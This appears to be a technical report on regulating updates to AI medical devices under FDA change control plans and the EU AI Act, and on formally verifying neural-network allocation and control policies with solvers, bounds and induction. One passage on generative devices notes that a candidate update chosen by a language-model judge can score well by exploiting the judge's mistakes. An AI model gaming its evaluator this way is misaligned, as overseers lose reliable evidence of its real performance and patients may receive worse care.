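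If a candidate fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the candidate. Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that the final text allows the manufacturer to test again if an investigation finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. That is sensible when, say, a technician mislabelled a batch of test scans. But manufacturers have much less reason to investigate a pass, so mistakes that helped a candidate are likely to go unnoticed. Retesting also weakens the original guarantee. If a bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing one test, it has nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests.

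For each change, the impact assessment compares the unchanged device with a version that has only that change, and sets out the benefits and risks. It also has to cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect, since three changes that each lower sensitivity by 2 points could together lower it by 6.

Many devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under that plan. The manufacturer can use an updated version for this comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

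#### Changes inside and outside a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model so that it gives fewer false alarms. Sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's. If the original catches 90% of episodes and the margin is 2 points, the manufacturer must show that the retrained model catches at least 88%. (The FDA's example leaves the numbers blank, but the agency advises manufacturers to fill them in wherever possible.) The manufacturer must also show that the drop in false alarms is statistically significant. A retrained model that meets both conditions can go into use without a new application.

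In a second version of the example, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this improvement but needs a new application to do so, because the plan mentioned neither prediction nor a method for testing it.

In another example, a device recommends ventilator settings, and its plan allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. After retraining, the manufacturer has to judge the model against a different reference standard (the method for deciding the correct answer) from the one in its protocol. The FDA would require a new application even though the plan described this change, because the approval applies only if the manufacturer follows the approved procedure, however good the model is.

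One real example is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original device. Within subgroups, it had to be non-inferior to the prior version. If later updates follow the same rules, the fixed targets will keep overall performance from falling below a set level, but performance in a subgroup could still drop slightly with each update.

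### How common and how precise the plans are

Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found one for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). A separate count in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, at 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

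These counts are hard to reconcile with each other and with a third. The 2024 count includes 15 radiology devices with plans. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which covers the period up to April 2026, finds 34 radiology AI devices with plans and dates 22 of them to 2025. That leaves only 12 for all other years, including 2024. Inconsistent public records may be part of the problem, since the reviewers had to resolve inconsistencies between the FDA's database and the device's own summary by hand for 9 of the 34 devices. In all three counts, most devices have no plan, though the radiology figures suggest that use is growing.

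The precision of the limits is harder to determine. Of the authorised plans that Dabek and colleagues examined, 90% reported a list of modifications, 83% a protocol and 72% an impact assessment. But a plan can report a protocol without giving any numbers. The radiology review scored devices' public documentation against eight points from the FDA's guidance. The average score was 5, and some devices scored 0. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining.

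The full plans may be more exact than these summaries, since manufacturers can withhold trade secrets from the public version. The FDA has presumably seen the numbers left out, but hospitals that rely on the summaries often haven't, so they may not know whether an update is allowed to miss 1% or 5% more of their patients.

### Planned changes under EU law

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, has a similar exception. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) contrasts this general approach with that of the United States, which leaves such rules to the agency for each sector. The Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against its requirements, before a high-risk system goes on sale, and Article 43(4) requires a new one after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this, roughly, as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the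 first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be. A provider might write "we will retrain the model every year on new scans" or "we will retrain the model every year, and sensitivity in each age group will stay within 2 points of the original". Both describe a change in advance, but only the second sets a limit that a test could show the provider had broken. If the first is enough, the exception could cover almost any retrained model that serves the same purpose. The article also notes that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device law, so a manufacturer may have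 to judge one update by two standards.

Providers still have time to resolve this, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Regulators elsewhere are moving towards the American model. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised principles for agencies that want to introduce predetermined change control plans.

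### What the metrics leave out

The main objection to these plans is that they limit a few metrics and leave out most of a device's behaviour. The FDA's own intensive care example supports this objection. The retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before but can do something new, and the manufacturer needs a new application because it wants to advertise the new ability. The example doesn't settle what should happen if the manufacturer doesn't advertise it and the alarm just starts to sound earlier, which could change how nurses respond.

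The FDA addresses this partly by limiting what can change. A plan should contain only a few specific modifications, all within the device's intended use, so most large changes in behaviour should still require a new application. The manufacturer also has to test the whole device after an update, including any specifications the update might have affected unintentionally.

The guidance also has an appendix of questions that go well beyond overall accuracy. The FDA asks which high-risk subgroups the manufacturer will test, which unusually difficult cases it will include, and how it will make sure that a gain in sensitivity doesn't reduce specificity too much. It also asks how the manufacturer will notice if performance declines for one group of patients after release, and whether it has a plan for going back to the previous version. These questions add to the list of measured behaviours but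 can't make it complete, and the FDA presents them as examples that won't all apply to every device.

The FDA comes closer to addressing the objection in the appendix, where it asks whether the manufacturer will rerun stored data from earlier patients through the updated model and tell patients and users about clinically meaningful differences. The rerun compares individual outputs, so it can reveal a change that nobody thought to define a metric for. If the intensive care alarm now sounded ten minutes earlier for a third of past patients, a rerun that recorded alarm times would show it. Clinicians would still have to decide whether the change was good, and the rerun would not show how the model behaves in situations absent from the stored data.

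The problem is worse for devices that write free text, because the metric may come from another model. Developers increasingly use a language model as a "judge" to grade this output and choose between candidate versions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for these judges. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asks how to evaluate a machine supervisor but doesn't say what evidence an update needs when a judge selected it. *When evaluation becomes intervention* proposes that manufacturers document a separate clinical evaluation of any update selected by a judge, because a candidate can score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

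## Proving limits on single allocation decisions

A verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs in a finite time. A small invented policy shows how this is possible. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, x₁ for a group's own demand and x₂ for the demand from other groups, and it allocates

a = 10 + 6 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 4 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

units. The limit is 18 units for every input in the range. The largest allocation is actually 16, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the limit holds, but proving it takes some work.

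### Intervals and straight-line bounds

The method that needs the least computation is again to pass intervals through the layers. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU unit lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second. The allocation is therefore at most 10 + 6 + 4 = 20. This bound is correct but doesn't show whether the allocation stays within a limit of 18, so the result is "unknown". The bound is too high because the method bounds each unit separately, although the two can't both reach 1. The first needs x₂ = 0 and the second needs x₂ = 1.

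Straight-line bounds keep it. If z, the input to a ReLU unit, runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, so each unit is at most (z + 1)/2. Substituting this gives

a ≤ 10 + 3(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 2(x₁ + x₂) = 13 + 5x₁ − x₂,

which is largest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it equals 18. That just proves the limit.

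The same method works on the network with the spike, where intervals failed. For demands from 0.6 to 1, all three ReLU units are active, so each one's output is exactly a straight line. The lines cancel, and the bound is 3, the true allocation.

A unit with a negative weight also needs a lower bound. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works, but the choice of α affects how tight the final bound is. Giraud and colleagues describe a family of methods called CROWN, whose basic version picks the slopes by a fixed rule. Another version, α-CROWN, adjusts them step by step to tighten the bound. Even the best slopes can leave a gap between the bound and the true maximum.

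### Splitting into cases

A verifier can close the gap by splitting the problem, for example by cutting the range of x₂ at 0.5 and using plain intervals on each half. In the lower half, the first unit is at most 1 and the second at most 0.5, so the allocation is at most 10 + 6 + 2 = 18. In the upper half, the first unit is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so the allocation is at most 10 + 3 + 4 = 17. Every input lies in one of the halves, so these two bounds prove the limit.

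The other option is to split on the ReLU units. Fixing each unit as active or inactive makes the network linear, so a solver can quickly find its maximum with a linear program. The maximum is 16 with both units active, 16 with only the first active, 14 with only the second, and 10 with neither.

| Method | Largest allocation it leaves possible |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 20 |
| Intervals, x₂ split at 0.5 | 18 |
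| Straight-line bounds | 18 |
| Straight-line bounds, x₂ split at 0.5 | 17.33 |
| All four cases of the two ReLU units | 16 (exact) |

In larger networks, branch-and-bound avoids checking most of the cases individually. It computes a quick bound for each case, drops the case if the bound is within the limit, and splits it further if not. It ends when no cases are left or when it finds a counterexample. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses this method. The β stands for extra parameters that build each split's conditions into the straight-line bounds.

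### Encodings for general-purpose solvers

Engineers can also translate the network into a problem for an existing solver. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU unit with output h, the translation adds a variable b that is either 0 or 1, together with four conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u · b, h ≤ z − l(1 − b).

The four conditions force h = z if b = 1 and h = 0 if b = 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. With these conditions, the solver finds that the maximum of 10 + 6h₁ + 4h₂ is 16. It normally starts from an easier problem in which b can take any value from 0 to 1. The four conditions are then equivalent to the straight-line bound, and the maximum is again 18.

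With l = −100 and u = 100, the encoding would still be correct, but the easier problem would have a maximum of 513, which would barely help the solver. Engineers therefore usually run a fast bounding method first to find tighter values of l and u.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver instead checks whether any input breaks the limit. For a stricter limit of 17, the solver first relaxes the ReLU constraints and finds a candidate counterexample at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, with h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0.5 and an allocation of 18. But x₁ + x₂ − 1 is 0 there, so h₂ should be 0. The solver therefore splits on the second unit and finds that the allocation is at most 17 if the unit is active and at most 16 if it is inactive. No input breaks the limit, and the solver never had to split on the first unit.

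### Three controllers and three engines

Zangooei and colleagues checked their three learned controllers with one engine of each kind: the SMT-based Marabou, the commercial mixed-integer solver Gurobi, and α,β-CROWN. Checking their limits requires comparing two runs of a policy, so they joined two copies of the network and fed x to the first and x + s to the second.

CMARS and Pensieve choose the option with the highest output, which is hard for verifiers to handle because any option might have the highest output. The researchers therefore wrote a separate query for each forbidden pair of choices. One query checks whether any permitted x and s make the first copy choose 3 units and the second choose 29. With both choices fixed, the query needs only 29 linear inequalities per copy. The limit holds if no query can be satisfied, and any query that can be satisfied yields a counterexample. This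 translation is exact, but it can require many queries. For the larger versions of CMARS, the robustness limit needs 210, twice as many as a monotonicity limit, because it forbids jumps in both directions. Each engine had 600 seconds per query, so checking one robustness limit could take up to 35 hours if the queries ran one after another.

#### The radio controller

Gurobi settled every query for the versions of CMARS with two layers of 32 units. A third layer adds only 1,056 weights and constants, but Gurobi then ran out of time on some queries. On the three-layer version with 15 allocation levels, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi did. That version also broke the limits more often than its two-layer counterpart.

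The two-layer version jumped from 3 units to 29 because of a shift only a tenth as large as the limit allowed for. When the smaller version dropped from 9 units to 1, the network's score for 9 units fell from 0.705 to −0.018, so the change did not result from a near-tie.

#### The video controller

Marabou could not run on Pensieve because the network first processes separate slices of its input, which Marabou doesn't support. The other two engines checked two versions of Pensieve, one with layers of 128 units (103,174 parameters) and one with layers of 64 (27,142 parameters). Both versions earned nearly the same reward throughout training, but the engines left about 45% fewer queries undecided on the smaller one.

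The engines settled most queries when the range covered the middle 60% to 80% of each input, but far fewer when it covered the full range of every input. Nineteen of Pensieve's inputs vary, so even a range covering 80% of each one includes only about 1.4% of the possible states by volume.

The researchers also checked copies of the policy saved every 10,000 steps during training. Some proved limits later failed, and the share of undecided queries changed from copy to copy, although the network size and input range stayed the same. Some later policies had more complicated boundaries between choices, which made them harder to analyse. An operator who retrains a verified policy therefore can't count on the next proof finishing in the same time, or at all.

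#### The rate controller

Aurora draws each change in its sending rate from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the network sets the mean. A positive draw raises the rate and a negative one lowers it. The robustness limit says that shifts of up to 0.01 in the inputs must not move the mean from 0.25 or more to −0.25 or less, or the reverse. If they did, one draw before the shift and one after would reverse direction in this way with a probability of at least 0.69², or about 48%. (The paper gives the same formula but puts the result at about 40%.)

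All three engines proved that the limits hold over the middle 70% of each input's range, but only Gurobi found the counterexamples on the full range before time ran out. Someone using only α,β-CROWN, the strongest of the three in open competition, would not have learned that the limits fail on the full range.

### The worst violation on a power grid

Power grid operators must repeatedly calculate how much each generator should produce. Neural networks can do this much faster than a conventional solver, about 60,000 times faster in one test by Giraud and colleagues. The researchers computed how badly the network could violate a limit, not just whether it could.

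The researchers compared two designs. The first predicts generator settings, and a separate solver then works out voltages and flows in the rest of the grid. The solver works by repeated approximation, which the verifier can't analyze, so it can check only the limits on generators. The second design predicts the voltage at every connection point, and a fixed linear formula then gives the currents. Engineers can add this formula to the neural network as extra layers, so the verifier can check the limits on power lines too.

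Power is harder because it is the product of voltage and current, and linear bounds on a product are loose. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the tightest linear bounds on xy allow any value from 0 to 0.5 at x = y = 0.5, where the true value is 0.25. The verifier has to split the ranges repeatedly to tighten the bounds.

Giraud and colleagues trained each network once normally and once with a penalty on the worst violation that basic CROWN could not rule out. The table gives the results for the networks that predict voltages. The generator figures are in the grid's standard units of power, and the line figures are the amount by which the squared current exceeds its squared limit.

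| Connection points | Worst generator violation in 5,000 tests (normal / penalty) | Proved bound for generators (normal / penalty) | Proved bound for lines (normal / penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 / 0.30 | 68.89 / 0.73 | 10.96 / 0.00 |
| 118 | 1.21 / 1.48 | 70.98 / 2.32 | 8.25 / 0.61 |
| 300 | 3.80 / 3.70 | 171.85 / 17.20 | 5.28 / 0.71 |
| 793 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 3,820 / 4.66 | 38.33 / 2.12 |

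The best result is the zero for lines on the smallest grid, which proves that no combination of loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values makes the network overload a line. Elsewhere, tests give a lower limit on the worst violation and proofs give an upper limit. For the network trained with the penalty, the worst generator violation on the 118-point grid is between 1.48 and 2.32. On the 300-point grid the range is much wider, from 3.70 to 17.20.

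The bound of 3,820 is implausibly large. If one unit is the customary 100 megawatts, it would be about 29 times the whole grid's nominal load. The researchers attribute such figures to loose bounds and to time limits of 100 to 300 seconds per search. When the verifier runs out of time on one value, the search moves on to a higher one, so the final bound is valid but may be far above the true value.

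This makes the gain from the penalty hard to interpret. The proved bound on the largest grid fell from 3,820 to 4.66, while the worst violation in the tests barely changed, and on the two smallest grids it rose. The penalty may have removed rare violations that the tests missed, or it may mainly have produced a network that is easier to bound. The operator has a much better guarantee either way, but on the largest grid, training took 42% longer and the share of individual loads that the network matched fell from 89.5% to 84.9%.

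Some of the remaining violations are more serious than others. A violation in a generator's setting is easy to correct because an operator can cap the setting. Voltages and line flows result from the physics of the grid and can't be capped in this way. On the largest grid, the proved bound on voltage violations fell from 53.0 to 0.35 units, which the researchers say may still be too high for wide use.

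### Hard problems and large networks

Part of the difficulty is unavoidable, because a verifier that was fast and complete on every ReLU network could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known method can do. Solving a 3-SAT problem means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Any such problem can be turned into a question about a ReLU network in which each variable is an input between 0 and 1. The unit ReLU(C − A − B) equals 1 if the values break the example clause and 0 if they satisfy it. The expression ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) is zero only when A is exactly 0 or 1, which rules out values in between. All these terms can be zero at once exactly when the clauses have a solution.

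Most practical networks do not encode logic puzzles, and the difficulty of verifying them depends on more than their size. A ReLU unit that is always active passes its input z on unchanged, so a verifier does not need to split it into cases. Replacing that unit with t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z), where t lies within the range of z, gives the same output but introduces two units that can each be on or off. The Relusplitter benchmark uses such changes to make verification harder without changing what a network computes.

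The yearly verification contest is the best evidence of what verification tools can handle. In the 2026 round, Ladner and colleagues list 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems use it, and some of those allow just one pixel to change. Another benchmark tests whether an image classifier keeps its answer when a camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. These problems cover tiny ranges around single examples. A benchmark that covers the entire state space of control systems uses networks with only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Allocation policies also need wide ranges, so these small networks are a better guide than the image classifiers to what a verifier can do for them.

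Even the best tools can fail on narrow ranges. One benchmark uses image classifiers that researchers had trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN, which won the contest in 2025 and 2026, failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems, or 5%. On one task, it left 6.6% of problems undecided for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider one, but on another task width made no difference.

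The tools are still far from being able to verify language models. The contest includes a benchmark on sentences, but the network that the tools check has about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof does not cover that step.

Learned controllers can also contain operations that verifiers don't support. Lin, He and colleagues collected networks for databases, video streaming, congestion control and job scheduling in *NN4SysBench*. The scheduler has about 3,000 parameters, but it takes 4,300 inputs and its longest chain of operations has 217 steps. To make it verifiable, they had to build a simplified version without the unsupported operations. They warn that a violation in such a version doesn't show that the original is unsafe. A proof that the simplified version is safe doesn't carry over to the original either. The same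 applies to Aurora, whose original network uses smooth activation functions. Zangooei and colleagues checked a version retrained with ReLU units, which performs about as well.

The contest is becoming more relevant to allocation. Its older file format could not describe two runs of the same network, so anyone checking a monotonicity or robustness limit over a whole range of inputs had to combine two copies of the network by hand. The format introduced in 2026 allows several runs and several networks, and one new benchmark uses it to check monotonicity limits on networks that help aircraft avoid collisions.

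### When a proof is wrong

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it and looking at the output. There is no comparable test when a verifier reports that a limit holds, so a bug in the verifier may go unnoticed.

Verification tools sometimes return faulty results in contests. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted results that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Under a strict check, SobolBox had 55, NeuralSAT had 5, CORA had 2 and the other four tools had none. SobolBox searches by sampling, and its developer says that its "holds" verdicts are not proofs. The counts include only detectable errors, because the contest records a false "holds" verdict as correct if no tool finds a counterexample.

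The organisers therefore include problems with known answers. One benchmark consists of 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems, half of which have a solution. Another, SoundnessBench, hides counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. In 2025 every problem in SoundnessBench had a counterexample, so any "holds" verdict pointed to a bug.

#### Rounding

Rounding can make a verdict wrong even if the verifier has no bug. The network with the spike allocates exactly 3 units at a demand of 1, so a limit of 3 holds there in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding the terms in the order of the formula gives 3.00098, which breaks the limit. Adding the two positive ReLU terms first gives exactly 3. Processors and software libraries may add the terms in different orders, so whether the network meets the limit can depend on which processor and library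 run it.

Kaulen and colleagues ran into this problem in 2025 when they scored the contest a second time, accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to a millionth. The error count rose from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for another tool, NNV, probably because a tool can correctly prove the original limit while a rival finds an input that violates it only under the looser scoring. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that falls short by up to 0.0001 in the output still earns points, but it no longer counts against a tool that proved the limit.

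An operator's simplest protection against rounding errors is to leave a margin below the limit. In the example with two inputs, the plain straight-line bound and the split intervals both reach exactly 18, so a rounding error could push the result over the limit. Combining the two methods gives 17.33, which leaves a margin much larger than the rounding error likely in such a small network. A verifier can also round every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so that its arithmetic never makes a bound too tight. PyRAT came third in 2026, and its developers guarantee protection against rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. They don't guarantee this for graphics processors, and PyRAT's 2026 entry used a machine with one.

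#### Checking the proof

A stronger remedy is for the verifier to record its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. For the limit of 18, the record could list the two straight-line bounds with multipliers of 6 and 4, and the range limits x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0 with multipliers of 5 and 1. The checker confirms that each bound is valid, then multiplies the bounds by their multipliers and adds them to get a ≤ 18. For a proof with splits, it also confirms that the cases cover the whole range. A faulty record would fail the check, so it doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers or whether its search code has bugs. The checker still needs exact or carefully rounded arithmetic, and a long search can produce a very large record.

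Kaulen and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal, and in 2026 a "holds" verdict still earned full points without a proof. Proofs are becoming more necessary as the tools get more complicated. The 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, combines nearly all the techniques described above, and its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A checked proof would let users rely on such a program's verdicts without trusting code that perhaps nobody has read closely.

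Until then, the practical substitute is to run several engines, which helps most when they settle the same queries. Zangooei and colleagues used three engines mainly to settle more queries. For the larger version of Pensieve, about 60% of the settled queries were settled by just one engine, so those verdicts had no cross-check. The engines were also not fully independent. Before running Gurobi, the researchers used fast bounding methods related to those in α,β-CROWN to decide which ReLU units could be fixed in advance, and a mistake in these methods could cause errors in both Gurobi and α,β-CROWN.

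Disagreements between engines are worth following up. On the three-layer version of CMARS with 30 levels, α,β-CROWN reportedly finished every query but detected fewer violations than Marabou. If it gave a definite verdict each time, their verdicts must have differed on at least one query. Running the network on Marabou's counterexamples would show which engine was wrong.

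## Checking sequences of decisions and designing policies that can be checked

A policy can pass every check on single decisions and still leave one job waiting forever. Suppose a machine has two processors. Job A needs both, while small jobs need one processor for two steps each, and a new small job arrives at every step. The policy starts the longest-waiting job that fits. When A arrives, one processor is busy with a small job that has one step left. A doesn't fit, so the policy starts the small job that has just arrived. At the next step, the older small job has finished and the newer one has one step left, so the machine is back in the same state. This repeats at every step, so A never runs.

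Each of these decisions is allowed, because no job gets more than the machine has and no processor stands idle while a job that fits is waiting. The second limit contributes to A's delay, because A can start only if the policy leaves a processor idle for one step. To check a limit such as "A starts within 100 steps", a verifier has to follow the consequences of each decision. That requires an environment model, a description of how the state can change after each allocation.

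### Unrolling, induction and invariants

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) describes such a system by its states, its starting states and a relation T(x, x′), which holds if the policy's decision in state x can lead to state x′. A state can have several successors because the environment can respond in more than one way.

The most direct method is to unroll the system for k steps. The verifier joins copies of the network, requires T to hold between each input and the next, and searches for a run from a starting state to a bad one. If it finds none, a violation may still occur at step k + 1. The computation required also grows quickly, since 100 copies of a network with 64 ReLU units contain 6,400 units. Finding an endless wait can be easier, because the verifier only needs to find a loop. In the example, the machine returns to the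 same state after one step.

Proving a limit for runs of any length requires induction. Suppose an engineer adds a rule that once the policy has passed over job A five times, it starts no more small jobs until A has started. Let w be the number of times the policy has passed over A. The claim is that w never exceeds 6.

Ordinary induction checks that the claim holds at the start and that every step preserves it. The second check fails here. A state with w = 6 and one processor busy can never occur, but the claim does not rule it out. From that state, the policy must pass over A again, which makes w = 7 and violates the claim.

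With k-induction, the verifier assumes that the claim has held for k states in a row. For k = 2, the state before w = 6 had w = 5, when the new rule already applied. No small job started then, and any that started earlier has finished, so both processors are free and A starts. Two good states in a row therefore never lead to a bad one. This proves the claim if the verifier also checks that it holds in the first two states of every run.

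The engineer could also strengthen the claim to "w never exceeds 6, and when w is 6 both processors are free". Every step preserves this stronger claim, which makes it an invariant, so ordinary induction works. Finding a useful invariant is the hard part, and no algorithm can do it in every case.

To check a limit that requires a good event to happen eventually, the verifier searches for k consecutive states without it. If no such sequence exists, the event happens at least once in every k consecutive states, so the proof also gives a deadline.

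Amir and colleagues used this method on Aurora, the policy that sets how fast a computer sends data. Earlier work had shown that Aurora sometimes lowers its rate even when network conditions are excellent, which breaks a limit on single decisions. Amir and colleagues proved within seconds that, while conditions stay excellent, at least one of any two consecutive decisions raises the rate. They also proved, in about 4.5 hours, that while data leaves the sender at least twice as fast as it arrives, at least one of any five consecutive decisions lowers the rate.

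### Reachable sets and random environments

Instead of searching for one bad run, a tool can compute a set that contains every state the system could be in after each step. Suppose a queue has a backlog of q units, between 9 and 11 units arrive per step, and the policy serves 10 + 0.5(q − 20). The next backlog is then

q′ = q + arrivals − service = 0.5q + arrivals.

If the backlog starts between 18 and 22, it stays there forever, since 0.5 × 18 + 9 = 18 and 0.5 × 22 + 11 = 22.

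A tool that bounds backlog and service separately loses the connection between them. It bounds service between 9 and 11, so it computes a next backlog between 18 + 9 − 11 = 16 and 22 + 11 − 9 = 24. After two steps its range for the backlog is 13 to 27, and after three it is 8.5 to 31.5. The tool can then no longer confirm a limit of 30, although the real backlog never exceeds 22. Much of the work on reachable sets aims to preserve such connections while keeping the sets simple enough to compute.

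When the environment is random, the useful limit is often on a probability. Suppose that in the first example, without the extra rule, a small job arrives at each step with probability 0.9 instead of always. A can start after the first gap in arrivals, and the chance that 100 steps pass without a gap is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Probabilistic model checking computes such probabilities for larger systems from a list of states and the probability of each transition. The main obstacle is the length of the list. If each of the 19 inputs of the radio controller CMARS could take only 10 values, there would be 10¹⁹ states.

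### When the environment model is wrong

The figure of 1 in 38,000 depends heavily on the arrival rate. If small jobs actually arrive with probability 0.99, the chance of 100 steps without a gap is 37%. Probabilistic model checking therefore needs accurate probabilities, because a seemingly small error in the model can change the result by a factor of about 10,000.

The other methods need only a list of what can happen, but the list must be complete. The proof that w never exceeds 6 assumes that small jobs take two steps. If a small job takes three, it can still occupy a processor when w is 6, and the policy then passes over A a seventh time. As with input ranges, an environment model that allows too much is safer than one that allows too little. For Aurora, Amir and colleagues let each new measurement take any value in the stated range and required only that consecutive inputs agree on the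 measurements they share.

The proof for Pensieve, the video policy, relies on narrower assumptions. It shows that Pensieve eventually stops requesting the highest quality on a poor connection, but only if each four-second segment takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download, so it doesn't cover a connection that stalls for 20 seconds.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers a yearly friendly competition for tools that check neural networks together with the systems they control. It contains two cases in which the result depends on the environment model. The report includes a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, where the pilot may choose among several accelerations that fit the advice. For one initial climb rate, two tools proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and both found a violation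 if the pilot always picks the worst.

The second case is a pendulum controller. In the benchmark, the controller acts every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it meets its limit. A fourth tool, immrax, can handle only controllers that act continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails to bring the pendulum to the permitted angles in time.

Allocation policies are harder to check than pendulum controllers in one way, because their environment includes other users and sometimes other learned policies. Agarwal, Arun and Seshan analysed "contracts" in congestion control and found that many of them lead to starvation, an extreme form of unfairness. Detecting one sender starving another requires a model with more than one sender.

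### From DeepRM to the 2026 competition

Some of the first results on learned schedulers concern DeepRM, which decides at each step whether to start one of five queued jobs or wait. Amir and colleagues studied a version with 10 processors and 10 units of memory. Earlier work had found states, possibly rare, in which DeepRM gave starting a job a higher probability than waiting although the machine was full. Amir and colleagues let the inputs for resource use take any value and proved that, whenever the queue holds identical jobs, DeepRM gives starting job 2 a higher probability than waiting. With such a queue, waiting is therefore never its most probable action, however full the machine is.

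The proof took seconds and needed no environment model. It covers one decision at a time, but it holds for every possible level of resource use, however the machine reached that level. When a limit over time follows from a limit on single decisions that holds in every state, proving the single-decision limit is usually the easiest way to prove the limit over time.

A newer scheduler, Decima, receives each job as a graph whose stages depend on one another. It passes information along the graph and scores each stage that is ready to run. Written out as an ordinary network, Decima would have more than 100 layers, while verifiers at the time typically handled fewer than 20. Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, built a tool that checks single decisions and goes through the possible sequences of scheduling choices, reusing the parts of the problem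 that don't change between steps. Sequences matter because a user can submit a job that benefits them only through its effect on later decisions.

Wu and colleagues proved that users can't gain by misdescribing their jobs in many, but not all, of the cases they checked. Each case covers a range around one particular set of jobs, so the result is weak evidence of how often a dishonest user would succeed on a real cluster. They left limits over the whole input range to future work.

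The 2026 competition report has more recent results on checking sequences of decisions. Four tools tried the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025 and solved essentially the same ones. The networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the controllers have at most 12 inputs. All 12 problems come from vehicles, aircraft, robots and other mechanical systems. Engineers can write equations for how these systems behave, but not for the demand on a data centre or phone network.

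Even with exact equations, several problems remain hard:

| Problem | What the tools achieved |
|---|---|
| Stabilising a quadrotor for 5 seconds | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes. JuliaReach proved it only for a much smaller set of starting states |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | CORA proved it after shrinking each dimension of the starting set to 40%, which leaves 2.6% of the volume |
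| Docking a spacecraft within a speed limit | No tool proved it for the full starting set |

In the docking problem, simulated runs stay orderly, but the set CORA computes grows until it is useless, as the backlog range did above. The speed limit depends nonlinearly on distance, which the tools handle badly. Sasaki and colleagues call the plant and the controller themselves relatively simple.

### Networks built to be checked

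Developers who know they will have to verify a policy can make verification easier before training starts. The simplest choice is a smaller network, which for Pensieve left far fewer queries undecided with almost no loss of reward.

Designers can also build a limit into the network. If every weight on the paths from one input to the output is zero or positive, raising that input can never lower the output, because ReLU never decreases. The network then meets a monotonicity limit exactly, without a verifier, and continues to meet it after retraining as long as those weights stay zero or positive.

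Monotonicity helps even more with sequences. In the backlog example, a larger backlog or more arrivals now never makes the next backlog smaller. The worst case over any number of steps therefore starts at 22 and has 11 arrivals at every step. Simulating that one run, in which the backlog stays at 22, replaces the calculation of reachable sets. This works only if the entire system is monotone, not just the policy. For example, if the policy served two more units for each extra unit of backlog, the policy would be monotone, but a larger backlog now would lead to a smaller one at the next step.

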